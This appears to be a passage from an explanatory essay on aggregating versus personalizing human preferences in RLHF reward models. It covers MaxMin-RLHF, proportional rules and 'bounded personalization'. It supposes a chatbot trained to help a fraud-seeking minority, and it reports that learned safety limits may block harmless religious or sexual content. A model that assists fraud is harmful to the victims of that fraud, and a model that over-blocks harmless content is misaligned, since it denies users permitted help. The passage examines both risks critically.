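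Supporters of personal rewards can reply that pooling doesn't avoid bad data either. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that averaging over inconsistent choices creates spurious patterns, and pooled reward models do exaggerate cues such as jargon. But a more flexible model can also memorise more, as LoRe did with real people's choices. So although there is reason to distrust pooled rewards, small groups' rewards still need to be tested on new choices before they are trusted.

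### Preferences that should not count

Some minority preferences are harmful, and a rule that protects minorities may protect those too. Suppose 1% of users want help with fraud. A chatbot that always refuses gives them very little reward, so MaxMin-RLHF could identify them as the worst-off group and train the chatbot to help them. A chatbot trained under a proportional rule would give an answer that helps with fraud about 1% of the time, which is far too often for a chatbot with millions of users.

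*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* proposes "bounded personalization", in which a chatbot adapts to each user only within safety limits that apply to everyone. These limits have to be kept separate from the trade-offs between groups' preferences, because a strong enough preference can outweigh safety if safety is only one reward in a sum. Training on individual users' choices has already lowered reward models' safety scores in some tests.

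Someone still has to decide what counts as harmful, and that decision can exclude a minority. Christian and colleagues suspect that some reward models have learned from their training data to associate words for minority groups with harm. A safety limit learned from the same data could block harmless religious or sexual content. Written limits are safer in this respect, because the people they affect can read them and object.
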